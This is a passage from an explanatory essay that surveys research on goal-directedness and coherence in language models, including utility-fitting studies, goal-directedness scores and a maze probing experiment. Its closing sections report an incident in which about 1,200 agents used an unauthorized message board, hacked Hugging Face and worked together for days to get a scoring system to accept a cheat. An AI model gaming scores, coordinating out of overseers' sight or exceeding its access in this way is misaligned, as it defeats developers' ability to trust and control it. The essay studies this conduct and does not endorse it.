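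Another problem with the measure is that bias and variance depend on what one scores. Kasparov played different moves in different games and still usually won, so his positions after twenty moves would show a great deal of variance, while his results would show little. Similarly, an agent that cheats in every run, but in different ways, might fail different unit tests each time and look like a hot mess. A consistent error also doesn't have to come from a goal. A model that always confuses two chemicals has a bias, but it isn't pursuing anything by confusing them.

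Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They describe language models as dynamical systems, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. RobertM replied, in a passage he had Claude Opus 4.5 write, that almost none of them produce grammatical English either. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so a property's rarity among all possible systems is a poor guide to whether training will produce it.

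In a reply to RobertM, one of the paper's authors agreed with some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author said that the paper had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within a single run are alike, and conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", though it still suggests that future AI is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the rise with length their most robust finding. They add that their method requires a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

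### Choices that fit a ranking

Other researchers have looked for coherent preferences directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Because a model's answers can vary, Mazeika and colleagues gave each event x an average utility μ and a spread σ, and looked for the values that best fitted the choices under the formula

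P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is below z. If two events are one unit apart and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the better one 76 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. Circular preferences were also rarer in larger models, and the largest showed them in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples. Choices made by coin toss would be circular in 25 percent of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

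These models therefore rank events quite consistently, but it is less certain that the ranking guides what they do. Mazeika and colleagues asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking carries over from one kind of question to another, but the models were only answering questions.

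A LessWrong reader objected to the forced choice, arguing that someone made to choose between two strange states of the world might reject the question but pick one anyway. That answer might have little to do with how they would act in a real situation. Someone replied that meaningless answers wouldn't be so consistent. The first reader thought they still might be, within this narrow kind of experiment.

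The method also doesn't distinguish indifference from one of Thornley's preferential gaps. GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but when the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they average over both orders, which turns it into a 50–50 choice and considerably improves the fit. But if GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, a small increase should make it choose the money. If it kept answering "A" over a wide range of sums, that would look more like a preferential gap. The average is 50–50 in either case, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model's preferences are complete.

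One of their findings suggests inconsistency over time. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and larger models fitted this pattern better. Suppose an agent divides each sum by one plus the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $750 now. It also prefers $1,500 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, at values of $107 and $77. After a year, the second choice will be the same as the first, so the agent will want to reverse it. An agent whose choices fit a ranking today can therefore rank the same options differently later. Mazeika and colleagues did not observe such a reversal, because they asked only about delays from the present.

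Asking for amounts tests consistency more strictly than asking for rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six language models estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $400 for a direct flight and $300 for one with a stop, she should pay $100 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates were far from consistent in this way, and no single utility function reproduced them. This shows how poorly a model can handle numerical preferences that it has to express one at a time, but not that its own preferences are inconsistent, since the models were judging somebody else's.

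### Preferences as incentives

People show that they want something by making an effort to get it, but choosing between "A" and "B" takes no effort. The LessWrong post *Do LLMs have desires* therefore proposes a test of effort. Experimenters tell a model that an event will happen if it performs well on a task, and see whether it does better for events it prefers. More effort has to produce better results on the task, or a motivated model will perform no better than an indifferent one.

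*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested how preferences relate to behaviour in seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. It first repeated the forced choices with religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of new choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and subject. In the behavioural experiments, however, these preferences did not act as incentives, so a model can have a very orderly ranking of countries without working harder for the ones at the top. This weakens the inference from consistent choices to a goal, though the result concerns events outside the task and leaves open how hard a model works at the task itself.

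### Using full ability towards a given goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, investigated that second question. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities towards a goal it has been given. This differs from measures like MEG, which ask how well a goal predicts behaviour. A weak model that does its best can be fully goal-directed in their sense. Their score is

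GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

so 0 means no better than acting at random, and 1 means that the model used all the ability it has.

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each of them as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 percent. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres, but its towers average 15.9. It has gained 0.9 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 1.8, so its score is 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could achieve by testing the necessary skills separately. For the tower, they had the model estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the choices of a builder who made the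 same errors.

They ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025, on this task and three others that involved planning and building two equal towers. Most models did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they too seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Separate checks showed that the longer text of the larger task didn't explain the drop.

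The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when tested on whether they would rebuild a collapsed tower. This suggests that goal-directedness, in this sense, is a fairly general trait of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

A model can score low because it lacks motivation or because it has a competing goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish on time, and a model may measure each block only once to meet those aims, even if the tower is worse as a result. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, so they can't distinguish between the two causes. They also had to leave out the reasoning models they tried, which frequently made up the environment's responses. The models they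 tested are now several generations old.

### A language model in a maze

A model may also fail because it misunderstands its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reaches a goal square in a fully visible grid. They varied the grid's size, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and its number of walls. The model chose the best available move 97 percent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 percent of the time in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's success did not depend on the goal being in a familiar place.

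Some grids contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it always fetched it and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards the key. Keys usually matter in games, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned this association in training and that it competed with the instructions.

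They then trained probes on the network's activity to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The best probes identified about three quarters of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they were poor at finding walls. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Some of the apparent failures of goal pursuit may therefore have come from errors in the model's representation of the grid. But in an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some of these matches would occur by chance. Overall, the reconstructed grids explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real ones did.

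The researchers used other probes to predict the next ten moves. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses. After the model had reasoned, the probe was better at predicting the next move, at 66 percent, but worse at predicting five moves. The model's activity therefore contains some information about a plan. The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker, because copying activity from another run changed its moves only when the researchers copied all layers at once.

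### Agents that cheated together

None of these experiments let a model work for days, and most used models much weaker than the latest ones. Evidence about newer agents comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine how the agents came to do this. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

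About 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, used a message board that nobody had authorized. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on a test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. The developers did not intend this, and the agents' efforts built on one another.

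This is hard to explain as random error. If long runs only made an agent's behaviour more random, 1,200 agents should not have spent days on the same cheat. But Hägele and colleagues expected error correction to make behaviour more consistent, and a shared message board may be a form of error correction. An agent that lost track of what it was doing could read what the others had found and continue. The aim may then have lasted partly because it was written down, without any single agent needing to keep it for long.

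The incident also fits a distinction that Hägele and colleagues draw between two sources of bias. A model may fail to adopt its training objective, or it may adopt an objective that its developers specified badly. They expected the second source to dominate in badly specified settings as models improved, so they recommended more research on models that exploit their rewards. Agents that spent days working to get a score accepted look like an example. If so, the incident supports the paper's practical advice but counts against the picture of AI that fails mainly by accident.

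It is less clear that the agents had a stable goal. A LessWrong discussion of the investigation quotes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. If that agent ran on the same model as the others, the model did not have a fixed goal of cheating, and an agent's goal depended on what it read and how it interpreted its situation. A single incident also doesn't show how often agents behave like this. Most failures could be random and harmless while a few are persistent and serious. An average over all errors would then mainly reflect the harmless ones.

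The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. Investigators could also give the same agents similar tasks that nobody scores. Agents that only wanted a high score should stop cheating, while agents with some further aim should look for another way to achieve it.
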